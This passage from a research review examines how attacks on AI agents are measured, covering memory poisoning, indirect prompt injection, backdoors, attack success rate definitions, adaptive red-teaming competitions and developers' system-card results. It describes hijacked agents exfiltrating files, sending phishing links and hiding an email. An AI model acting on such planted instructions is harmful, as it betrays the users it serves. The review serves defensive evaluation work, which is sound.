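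- T3: the harm occurs in a later session, through the agent's memory.
- T4: the delay has no fixed relation to sessions. Either someone hid a backdoor in the model during training and it waits for a trigger, or the agent's behaviour drifts after long exposure to biased material.

The refund fraud is a T3 attack. As in the expense report example, each session looks routine and neither contains the whole attack.

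The table gives the number of papers in each category. Chu counted a paper more than once if it fitted several categories, so the 116 papers produce 144 entries.

| Layer | Typical threat | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | Jailbreaks and backdoors | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Reasoning and planning | Hijacked goals | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | Memory poisoning | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
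| 4. Tool use | Indirect prompt injection | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination between agents | A compromised agent that misleads others | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Outside software and models | Malicious tools or packages | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Oversight | Harm that nobody can trace | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Chu emphasizes the bottom right corner, where layers 5 to 7 meet T3 and T4. It has only nine entries, or 6.3 per cent, and Chu argues that researchers are neglecting the most severe threats. The number is less striking than it looks. Layers 5 to 7 have 38 entries in total, and the two slow classes have 39. If layer and timescale were unrelated, the corner would have about

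38 × 39 ÷ 144 ≈ 10

entries. Researchers pay less attention to the upper layers and less attention to slow attacks, but the counts give no sign that they particularly avoid the combination. Nor can a count of papers show which threats are the most severe.

Chu also coded every paper alone, without a second person checking the decisions, and doesn't claim that any count is more precise than plus or minus one paper, so a cell with one entry could really be empty. When a paper was ambiguous, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time class, which would make slow attacks look rarer. Chu included 26 recent papers specifically because they covered topics with few other papers, which worked in the opposite direction.

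The time classes are useful even if the counts are rough, but their boundaries need to be clearer. Chu's definition of T4 includes delays that depend on an arbitrary trigger, while the coding rules limit T4 to backdoors in the model and drift. Some planted memories in MemPoison have no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the end-of-month accounts. These would be T3 under the coding rules but could be T4 under the definition. T4 also includes drift that nobody caused on purpose, which a test of attacks would have to leave out.

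Chu proves that a defence that reads only one layer can't detect an attack whose malicious content appears only in another. Such a defence receives the same input with or without an attack, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. The proof is sound, but many long-horizon attacks don't meet its conditions because they cross several layers. In the refund example, the hidden text arrives in a document, moves into memory and finally leads to a payment, and a defence could intervene at any of these points. Chu discusses such attacks too, and recommends defences at every layer. A threat model used for testing should therefore list every layer an attack passes through, not just the one where it enters.

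### Have benchmarks caught up with slow attacks?

None of the benchmarks that Chu surveyed tests T3 or T4 attacks. This finding is out of date for T3, because MemoryDojo, Trojan Hippo and the other 2026 memory benchmarks all test later sessions.

The finding was also slightly overstated even at the time, because AgentLAB, which came out two months before Chu's search ended, includes memory poisoning, and ASB tested poisoned plans in 2024.

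Most of the gap remains for T4. The memory benchmarks all start with planted malicious content and look for its effects through memory, so they don't test for backdoors in the model. They don't test gradual drift either. Chu expects detecting drift to require monitoring an agent over hundreds of sessions, but Trojan Hippo's longest tests had about 100 and MemoryDojo's had 60. AgentLAB's shopping example of objective drifting takes place within one task, so it is T2 despite the similar name.

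Chu's own survey contains a possible exception, BackdoorLLM, which it describes as a benchmark for eight kinds of backdoor and lists under T4. This is consistent with Chu's claim about T4 benchmarks only if Chu means that none of them tests T4 attacks on complete agents.

A later review uses a different scheme altogether. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe each threat by four attributes:

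T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

In Baek and colleagues' scheme, S is the part of the system the attack affects, B is the boundary it crosses (such as the one between an agent and its tools), P is the security property it violates, and A is the kind of agent researchers have tested it on. Chu's four attributes are the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The schemes overlap on the goal and partly on the entry point. Baek and colleagues deliberately leave out the order of events, so their scheme can record that an attack affects both memory and tools, but not that it reached the memory three sessions before the agent used the tool.

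### NIST's questions and definitions

A testable specification would define the attacker, the environment and the scoring rule precisely enough for two laboratories to run the same test. NIST has so far produced questions and definitions, but no such specification.

In January 2026, NIST published a request for information on agent security and gave the public until 9 March to reply. NIST asked how to assess the security of a particular agent, since not every threat applies to every agent. This was one of nine questions it prioritized for respondents with little time. It also asked how threats vary with the model, the harness and the tools, and how far developers can reverse an unwanted sequence of actions. The three broad categories of risk in the request are a start on a list of threats, but the request contains no test.

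The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. That includes an assistant that sends payments, but probably not one that only answers questions, even if an attacker has poisoned its memory and made it give bad financial advice.

In February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme for developing standards. It could eventually lead to a common test, but it isn't a specification.

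NIST's most relevant document is a draft taxonomy of attacks, SP 2400-102, released on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a new index of them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. These categories cover much of what a threat model needs, but a life-cycle stage is a coarse measure of time. Knowing that an attack happens after deployment doesn't identify the session in which the attacker acts or the one in which the harm occurs.

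NIST says the draft is meant to establish a common language for other standards and guides to use, so it is a vocabulary. That would still be a practical improvement, because researchers use terms such as "white-box" inconsistently.

Official terms are still changing. In January, NIST wrote about "AI agents". By October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, had replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in a nearly identical definition. The new definition appears in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

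These are the agents that long-horizon attacks threaten, but the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's actions, which excludes hijacked agents. An organization may not know which kind of incident it has until it has looked for a planted instruction. The ten practices, which include monitoring agents and keeping evidence, could help in both cases, but they cover how to prepare for and respond to incidents, not how to measure an agent's resistance to attack.

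Chu finds similar gaps in older and broader rules. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives organizations terms for managing risk but no procedure for measuring T3 or T4 threats. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter how they work. According to Chu, neither the Act nor its technical standards address attacks that arrive through tool outputs or persist in memory. A company may therefore have no agreed way to show that its agent meets the Act's requirement.

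### OWASP's list and MITRE's catalogue

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks that developers can check for in case they have overlooked something, and others have built on it. Ganglani's blog post *AI Agent Attack Surface Map and Security Checklist* (2026) matches eight ways an attacker can get into an agent with OWASP's risks and adds a printable checklist.

A risk on such a list can cover very different attacks. Chu examined OWASP's separate list for language model applications, which puts three attacks under prompt injection. One plants false documents in a searchable store, another is a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, and the third adds optimised text to a request. Each needs a different defence, and Chu argues that developers choose the wrong controls because the attacks share a label. That criticism seems harsh for a list meant to raise awareness, but it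 is a good reason not to use the list as a test. An agent could resist one of the three attacks and fail against the other two, so a single pass or fail result for prompt injection would be misleading.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue that gives attack techniques standard names, so that two organizations can tell whether they have seen the same technique. Its entry on memory describes how an attacker can get content into an agent's memory, but a tester would still have to decide how many attempts to allow, how many sessions to run and what counts as success.

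Baek and colleagues consider the OWASP and MITRE frameworks practical knowledge for building threat models, but warn that a framework can list a threat before anyone has systematically tested it on a working agent. Of the 66 studies in their review, they examined 22 that had carried out attacks on agents and released material such as code or test cases. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on single agents through prompts, memory or tools, and less of it covered persistent and long-horizon threats. They caution that this finding describes the studies they selected, and that other studies may have filled some of the gaps.

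## Why can results from different studies not be compared?

Studies of agent security mostly use different tests, and they often mean different things by "attack success rate" (ASR). In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks or datasets across the 86 papers on threats to agents, and 93 of these appeared in only one paper. Of the 31 that appeared in more than one, only four were built specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART. The other 27 came from tests of general ability or of plain language models.

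Some of this is normal in a young field, because every new benchmark starts with one user. But anyone choosing between two defences against prompt injection usually has to retest both, because the published results use different benchmarks and different measures.

### One name for several events

The main result in 66 of the 86 papers is an attack success rate (ASR) or a similar score. Depending on the paper, the score may measure how often an agent stored a malicious record, retrieved it, started the attacker's task or finished it.

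Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, measured several of these events for the same attack. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built MemSecBench.) The attacker adds a few malicious examples to the memory or document store that an agent consults, and the agent should retrieve them whenever a request contains a certain trigger. The targets were a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. Averaged over 12 set-ups, the results were:

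- 81.2 per cent for retrieval, which required every example the agent retrieved to be malicious
- 59.4 per cent for the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop, counting only cases where retrieval had succeeded
- 62.6 per cent for the final effect, such as a collision

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80 per cent, which matches the retrieval figure. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a later paper on deceptive web pages, repeats "over 80% success rates" without mentioning retrieval. A reader could easily take that to mean the attack caused harm four times in five.

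The three rates also can't be treated as successive stages. For the question-answering agent running on Llama 3, retrieval succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time in one set-up, but the final effect occurred 72.3 per cent of the time. If the final effect had required both earlier events, it could have occurred in at most about 49 per cent of cases. A mixture of malicious and genuine examples may sometimes have been enough to cause it. The agent may also have failed for unrelated reasons, since it was right only 47.5 per cent of the time without an attack.

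The gap between stages can be much larger. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on imitations of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker could only write posts, comments and similar entries. Its intermediate rate counts the cases in which the agent turned from the user's task to the attacker's, while its end-to-end rate counts only those in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

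| Model | Intermediate ASR (%) | End-to-end ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 51.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 1.2 |

The choice of stage changes the result by a factor of five for o1 and about 19 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's end-to-end figure represents a single success in 84 test cases. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability, since many started the attacker's task but couldn't finish it. The end-to-end rate better measures the harm those agents could do in 2025, while the intermediate rate better indicates the risk from more capable agents, which might finish what they start.

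Later users of a benchmark can report either how often attacks divert the agent or how often they succeed end to end. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence on WASP and cautiously counts any diversion from the user's task as a success for the attacker. The defence reduced that rate to zero, so its end-to-end rate must also be zero. The undefended agent's diversion rate is harder to reuse because it would look far too high beside another study's end-to-end rate.

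Studies that use the same benchmark can also define a successful attack differently. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses 949 AgentDojo cases and describes an attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool. AgentDojo's original rule requires the agent to complete the attacker's whole goal. Suppose that goal is to book an expensive Paris hotel and email out the user's details. An agent that only booked the hotel could count as hijacked under the looser rule, if researchers applied it literally, but not under the original one.

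Two studies can report the same attack success rate (ASR) but measure different things. Agent Security Bench and *Towards Action Hijacking of Large Language Model-based Agent* (2024) both report an average ASR of 84.30 per cent. In Agent Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues counted how often agents used an attacker's tool under a mixed attack, averaged over 13 models whose individual rates ran from 40.75 to 100 per cent. *Towards Action Hijacking* tests an attack that makes an application assemble harmless-looking information from its own database into harmful instructions, and its average covers a code generator, a database assistant and a medical assistant.

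### A worked example

Suppose a tester attacks an agent's memory in 100 runs. These numbers are invented. The agent stores the malicious content in 80 runs, retrieves it in 60 of those 80, and acts on it in 30 of those 60. The tester could report any of these as the attack success rate:

| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ÷ 100 | 80% | How often does the agent store the content? |
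| 60 ÷ 80 | 75% | Once the agent has stored it, how often does it come back? |
| 30 ÷ 60 | 50% | When it comes back, how often does the agent act on it? |
| 30 ÷ 100 | 30% | How often does the whole attack work? |

All four answers are correct, and the fourth is the product of the first three, as in XSPI-Bench. Published studies differ in the same way. Dash and colleagues report the first answer as their attack success rate, while MemHarmBench's main rate would be a fifth answer, 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent.

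The choice can also hide the effect of a defence. Suppose a new filter halves the number of runs in which the agent stores the content, from 80 to 40 out of 100, and the later stages work as before. The agent then retrieves the content in 30 runs and acts on it in 15. The whole attack now works 15 per cent of the time instead of 30, but the agent still retrieves the content in 75 per cent of the runs that stored it and acts on it in 50 per cent of the runs that retrieved it. If a study reported only those last two rates, the filter would appear to have no effect.

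### Different numbers of attempts

Two studies can define success the same way but give the attacker different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

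Their main examples are jailbreaks of chat models. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent against the same Llama 2 model. For the new method, the researchers had collected 392 responses to each harmful request and scored the most promising one. For the older method, they had collected one response. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

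1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98 per cent

so the extra attempts could account for much of the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

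Agent studies have the same problem. Shahriar and colleagues found one measure, the ensemble attack success rate, that counts an attack as successful if any of several versions of a prompt works. This rate shouldn't appear in the same ranking as a rate from single attempts.

### Errors by model judges

Many studies use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. If the judge makes mistakes, the measured rate is

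measured ASR = (t × α) + (f × (1 − α))

where α is the true ASR, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate, 50 per cent, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The judge could still give one system 60 per cent and the other 46. This happens if t is 90 per cent and f is 30 per cent for the first system, while t is 76 per cent and f is 16 per cent for the second. The first looks less secure only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

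A judge's overall accuracy is therefore enough to validate a comparison only if the judge makes almost no mistakes. The automated judge in OS-Harm, the benchmark for desktop agents, had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79 against human annotators. (F1 combines missed successes and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the best.) A judge with those scores makes enough errors that they could favour one agent over another. By contrast, the judge in *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matched the human annotators on 99.55 per cent of the 672 decisions checked, or all but about three.

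A perfect judge would not help if the test cases were poorly chosen. One jailbreak study treated ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's rules. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread them, they considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. If a model answered the two allowed requests, its answers still raised the attack's success rate.

### Chance variation between runs

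An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. Baek and colleagues note that the same prompt and model can produce different sequences of actions if the memory, the tool responses or the other agents' messages change. With only one run per case, researchers can't tell how much of a result is due to chance.

Results vary much more in some tests than in others. Wu and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times with two models, using a setting that minimized randomness, and the standard deviation averaged 1.73 percentage points. In Trojan Hippo, reordering the harmless sessions could produce a standard deviation of over 30 points. A five-point difference between two agents might therefore be meaningful in the first test but would be meaningless in the second.

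Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few cases. With 84 independent cases, as in WASP, a success rate of 16.7 per cent has a standard error of about four points. Running the same cases again would improve the estimate for those cases, but it would not show how the agent handles others.

### Missing utility and false alarms

Of the 66 papers that report an ASR or similar score, only 19 also report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack, and only 14 report how many tokens or how much time the attack took. Without a measure of ordinary work, a low ASR may only mean that the agent can do very little, as with Mixtral-8x7B in Agent Security Bench.

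Some studies report lost utility as a security result. In RAS-Eval, a benchmark with real tools, attacks reduced task completion by 36.8 per cent. That figure measures disruption, which could mean that the attacker took control of the agent or merely confused it.

Studies of detectors also need a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and it matters more for agents that work for a long time. A rate of 1 per cent sounds low. But if an agent reads 100 harmless tool outputs during a task, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

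1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If each alarm stops the agent, a detector that looks excellent in a short test could interrupt most long tasks.

### The same model in different harnesses

When researchers publish results, they often name the model but give little detail about the software around it, called the harness. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in six set-ups of open-source web-agent harnesses, using 505 attack tasks. The attacks were harmful requests from users, planted instructions and deceptive web pages. GPT-4o resisted 83.79 per cent of them in a harness called Agent-E but 42.89 per cent in Skyvern 2.0.

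The choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. Average resistance ranged from 57.7 to 79.8 per cent across the harnesses and from 58.3 to 77.1 per cent across the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average resistance of any model, but in Agent-E it resisted fewer attacks than GPT-4o, which had the second-lowest average. A ranking of models from one harness may therefore be wrong for another, or even for the next version of the same product. Resistance averaged 78.2 per cent in Skyvern 1.0 and 58.0 per cent in Skyvern 2.0.

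These figures leave out tasks that the agent couldn't do. Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task. If the agent failed both, they excluded the case, because the agent might have been incompetent rather than secure. This gave Agent-E an attack success rate of 20.2 per cent. The rate would have been about 12 per cent if they had counted every task, since Agent-E could do 61.3 per cent of them. Excluding these cases gives a better comparison of agents' resistance to attack, but it overstates how often Agent-E would do harm today.

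Wu and colleagues also included web tasks with no malicious text. In one, an agent choosing a course might fill in a credit card field although nothing told it to. One harness, SeeAct, took the unsafe action in 50.0 per cent of these cases and in 49.4 per cent of the cases with planted instructions. A tester who ran only the cases with planted instructions would have blamed those instructions for failures that happened about as often without them.

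### Three levels of compromise

In September 2026, Baek and colleagues proposed splitting attack success into three levels:

- Model compromise: malicious content changes the model's response.
- Agent compromise: the attack changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action.
- System impact: the attack causes a change that a tester can verify and that is unauthorized, harmful or persistent.

This would put many of the results above in different categories. WASP's intermediate rate measures agent compromise, and its end-to-end rate measures system impact. The 84.30 per cent in Agent Security Bench also measures agent compromise, because the attacker's tools in that benchmark only return a fixed sentence. A study that counts harmful text in a reply measures model compromise, however high its success rate.

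Memory poisoning is harder to assign to a level. When the agent in the expense report example saves the false rule, its state has changed, which is agent compromise. But the saved rule is also a persistent, unauthorized change that a tester can verify, so it could count as system impact before any summary is wrong. Two laboratories could reasonably classify it differently. Baek and colleagues leave open how to define and validate the levels so that they mean the same thing in different tests. The levels also don't specify a denominator or a number of attempts, so researchers would still have to state both.

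### What studies should report

Shahriar and colleagues recommend that researchers state the denominator and success condition for every rate, and give the end-to-end rate alongside any rate from an earlier stage. They also recommend reporting utility under the same attack. Finally, they recommend reporting how many tokens and how much time attacks and defences take, so that readers can tell whether an attack needs few enough of both to be a practical threat.

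The first recommendation would do the most good for the least effort. In the invented example, it would mean publishing four numbers (100, 80, 60 and 30), from which a reader could calculate every rate in the table. Even if studies followed all three recommendations, they would still differ in their judges, harnesses and numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judges' accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting false-positive rates and recording everything that could change a run, including the model version, tools, permissions and initial memory.

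Researchers have to plan for valid comparisons before they run the tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards, because few studies keep detailed enough records of individual attempts. They had to run new experiments for their own case study.

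## What happens when attackers adapt to the test?

A fixed set of attacks makes agents easier to compare, but it measures resistance only to the attacks in the set. Real attackers can look up a published benchmark, try something that isn't in it, and try again if that fails. The attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Let F be the attacks in the test, and A all the attacks that are possible under the same threat model. F is part of A, so, apart from chance and scoring errors,

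average success rate in F ≤ highest success rate in F ≤ highest success rate in A

An attacker who finds the best available attack will do at least as well as the test suggests. How much better depends on how well the test covers the available attacks, and a test of long-horizon attacks will inevitably cover few of them. If an attacker can choose between ten texts at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Testers also can't always replay a recorded attack, because the attacker's third message may make no sense if the agent answers the second one differently.

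The bound applies to a skilled attacker's best result, not to how often attacks succeed in daily use, because many real attackers know less about the agent than the testers do.

### New attacks on an old benchmark

New attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran AgentDojo on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted the benchmark's attacks best. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organized a red-teaming exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and developed new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases.

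The red team developed its attacks on a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's office suite and measured them on tasks it had held back, so the 81 per cent rate doesn't come from fitting each text to its test case. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed information about the agent's surroundings. But the team did fit the attacks to one version of Claude, so the rate might be much lower for another model. Anthropic has since replaced that version several times.

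CAISI also added three kinds of attacker goal that AgentDojo lacked: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalized phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three. A benchmark can therefore become outdated because it leaves out some harms, even if its attack texts still work.

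Published defences, like models, are vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that had reported attack success rates of zero. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo cases. A contest attack counted only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so the contest's success rates use a stricter standard.

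The word "adaptive" can refer to two advantages an attacker may have. In machine learning research, it usually describes an attacker who knows how the defence works. Security researchers use it for an attacker who interacts with the target repeatedly and refines the attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". An attacker can have either advantage without the other, so a study that reports an "adaptive attack" should specify which it means.

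He and colleagues trained small models to resist prompt injection, then tested them against ready-made attacks and against attackers who kept rewriting their text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who made around 250 tries succeeded in up to 10 per cent of 40 cases. Some of that difference arises because He and colleagues picked those 40 cases from ones in which simple attacks already worked on an unprotected model.

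### How repetition changes the risk

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and numbers of attempts, in per cent.

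| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 22 | 63 |
| 2 | 18 | 64 | 98 |
| 8.5 | 59 | 99 | almost 100 |

Fifty attempts isn't many for someone who can email an agent or post comments on a site it reads. A benchmark that tries each attack only once can make a model look safe even where attackers can keep trying.

The formula gives the wrong answer when the attempts aren't independent or the cases aren't equally difficult. In CAISI's repeated tests, for example, the average success rate across five attacker goals was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. The formula would have predicted almost 100 per cent with 25 attempts.

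Differences between the goals could explain this. If attacks achieved four of the five goals 71.25 per cent of the time and never achieved the fifth, the average success rate for one attempt would be 57 per cent. After 25 attempts, they would almost certainly have achieved the first four but not the fifth, which gives 80 per cent. These rates are invented, but CAISI did find that some goals were much harder than others. If success rates differ between goals, applying the formula to their average gives a higher result than applying it to each goal separately and averaging the results.

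Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, one that operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, show a similar pattern. According to SuperAlign's account of the system card, an automated attacker succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. If the attempts had been independent and the cases equally hard, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6 per cent. Some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others.

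Whether repeating an attack helps also depends on how random the agent's responses are. If an agent always responds to the same text in the same way, a success rate of 2 per cent means that the attack works in one case out of 50. Repeating it in the other 49 achieves nothing, so the attacker has to change the text.

Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds out why an attempt failed may have a better chance on the next one, so the formula could understate the risk. The defender can also learn. A company might block a sender after three suspicious emails, so the 50th attempt would never reach the agent.

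Persistent memory makes attempts harder to count. Each later session that retrieves a planted instruction gives the attack another chance to work, but those chances are closely related because the text and the agent stay the same. An agent that ignored the text in one session may well ignore it in the next, so raising a single-session rate to the power of the number of sessions could give a badly wrong estimate.

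### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Unlike a fixed test, a competition lets people look at an agent's response and come up with a better attack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

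The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message is meant to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

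Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are low partly because Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including abandoned ones. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. The overall success rate is about 3.2 per cent of all attempts, but would be 12.8 per cent if only the 67,634 submissions were counted.

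The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. A beginner who fails 100 times lowers the rate and makes the model look safer, but an expert can hijack it just as easily. A few skilled participants were responsible for a disproportionate share of the results. The proportion of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is less sensitive to the mix of attackers. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 out of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. (The main results leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

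Even that figure is far below what the formula would give. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80 per cent of scenarios. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

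Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate against all the models throughout the competition. The rate should have fallen if participants were using up a small stock of weaknesses, so a longer competition would probably have produced more successful attacks.

In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would often have to guess both. The paper therefore calls its results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, but that is too strong, because better attackers with the same information might have succeeded more often. The results probably overstate how often a poorly informed outsider would succeed and understate how often a well-informed expert would.

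The competition also left out long-horizon attacks. Each scenario had one place for the attacker's text, near the end of a prewritten conversation. The agent then acted for a single turn, in which it could call several tools. Participants could adapt from one attempt to the next, but unlike AgentLAB's attacker, they couldn't respond to the agent during an attack.

### Attacks collected from weaker models

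After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks as a fixed test and ran them on all 13 models, plus two others. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5 per cent against Opus 4.5. They succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

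The result for a strong model depended heavily on where the attacks came from. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that successful attacks tended to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way around.

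A tester who collects attacks against a weak model and runs them on a strong one should therefore expect the score to overstate the strong model's security. The public part of the competition's data is an extreme case. To avoid helping real attackers, Gray Swan released only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Rerunning them on those closed models would probably give success rates close to zero. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set, which is a much better test.

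Some attacks that had succeeded against a model also failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on that same model. A fixed set of past successes therefore needs repeated runs, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What developers publish

AI developers report their own tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models. A developer can attack a model before release and with its safeguards switched off, which outsiders usually can't do. But each developer chooses the attacks, the setting and the form of the score.

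The table shows some prompt-injection results from cards published in 2026. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6.

| Model and date of results | Setting | Attacks or attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
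| GPT-5.5, April | Connectors to outside services | Known attacks | A robustness score, where higher is better |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Web browser | Success counted per attempt | 31.5% success without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding | Adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Content that an agent processes | Average across OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% success |

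These results can't be used to rank the two companies' models. A browser agent may read pages that anyone can edit, while a coding agent may see only a few files. The attackers also differed. The known attacks in the GPT-5.5 test are weaker evidence about new attacks than the adaptive ones in the Fable 5 test.

A reader also has to know whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If the attacker succeeds in only 0.41 per cent of scenarios with 200 attempts at each, the model is close to immune in that setting. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives both kinds of rate for the browser.

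Results from one setting can be useless for predicting results in another. In SuperAlign's figures for Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the same model worked as a computer-use agent, attackers' success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with safeguards such as classifiers. That is a much smaller improvement than safeguards made for Opus 4.8 in the browser, but the Opus 4.8 figures count single attempts, so some of the difference may come from the attacker having fewer chances.

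Anthropic and OpenAI both now use automated attackers. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with Gray Swan's Shade, and OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already did too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. By August, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find and fix weaknesses, so the low rate may partly reflect practice against that attacker. A test with an attacker that wasn't used to improve the model would be stronger evidence.

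Gray Swan's tests provide some of that evidence. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

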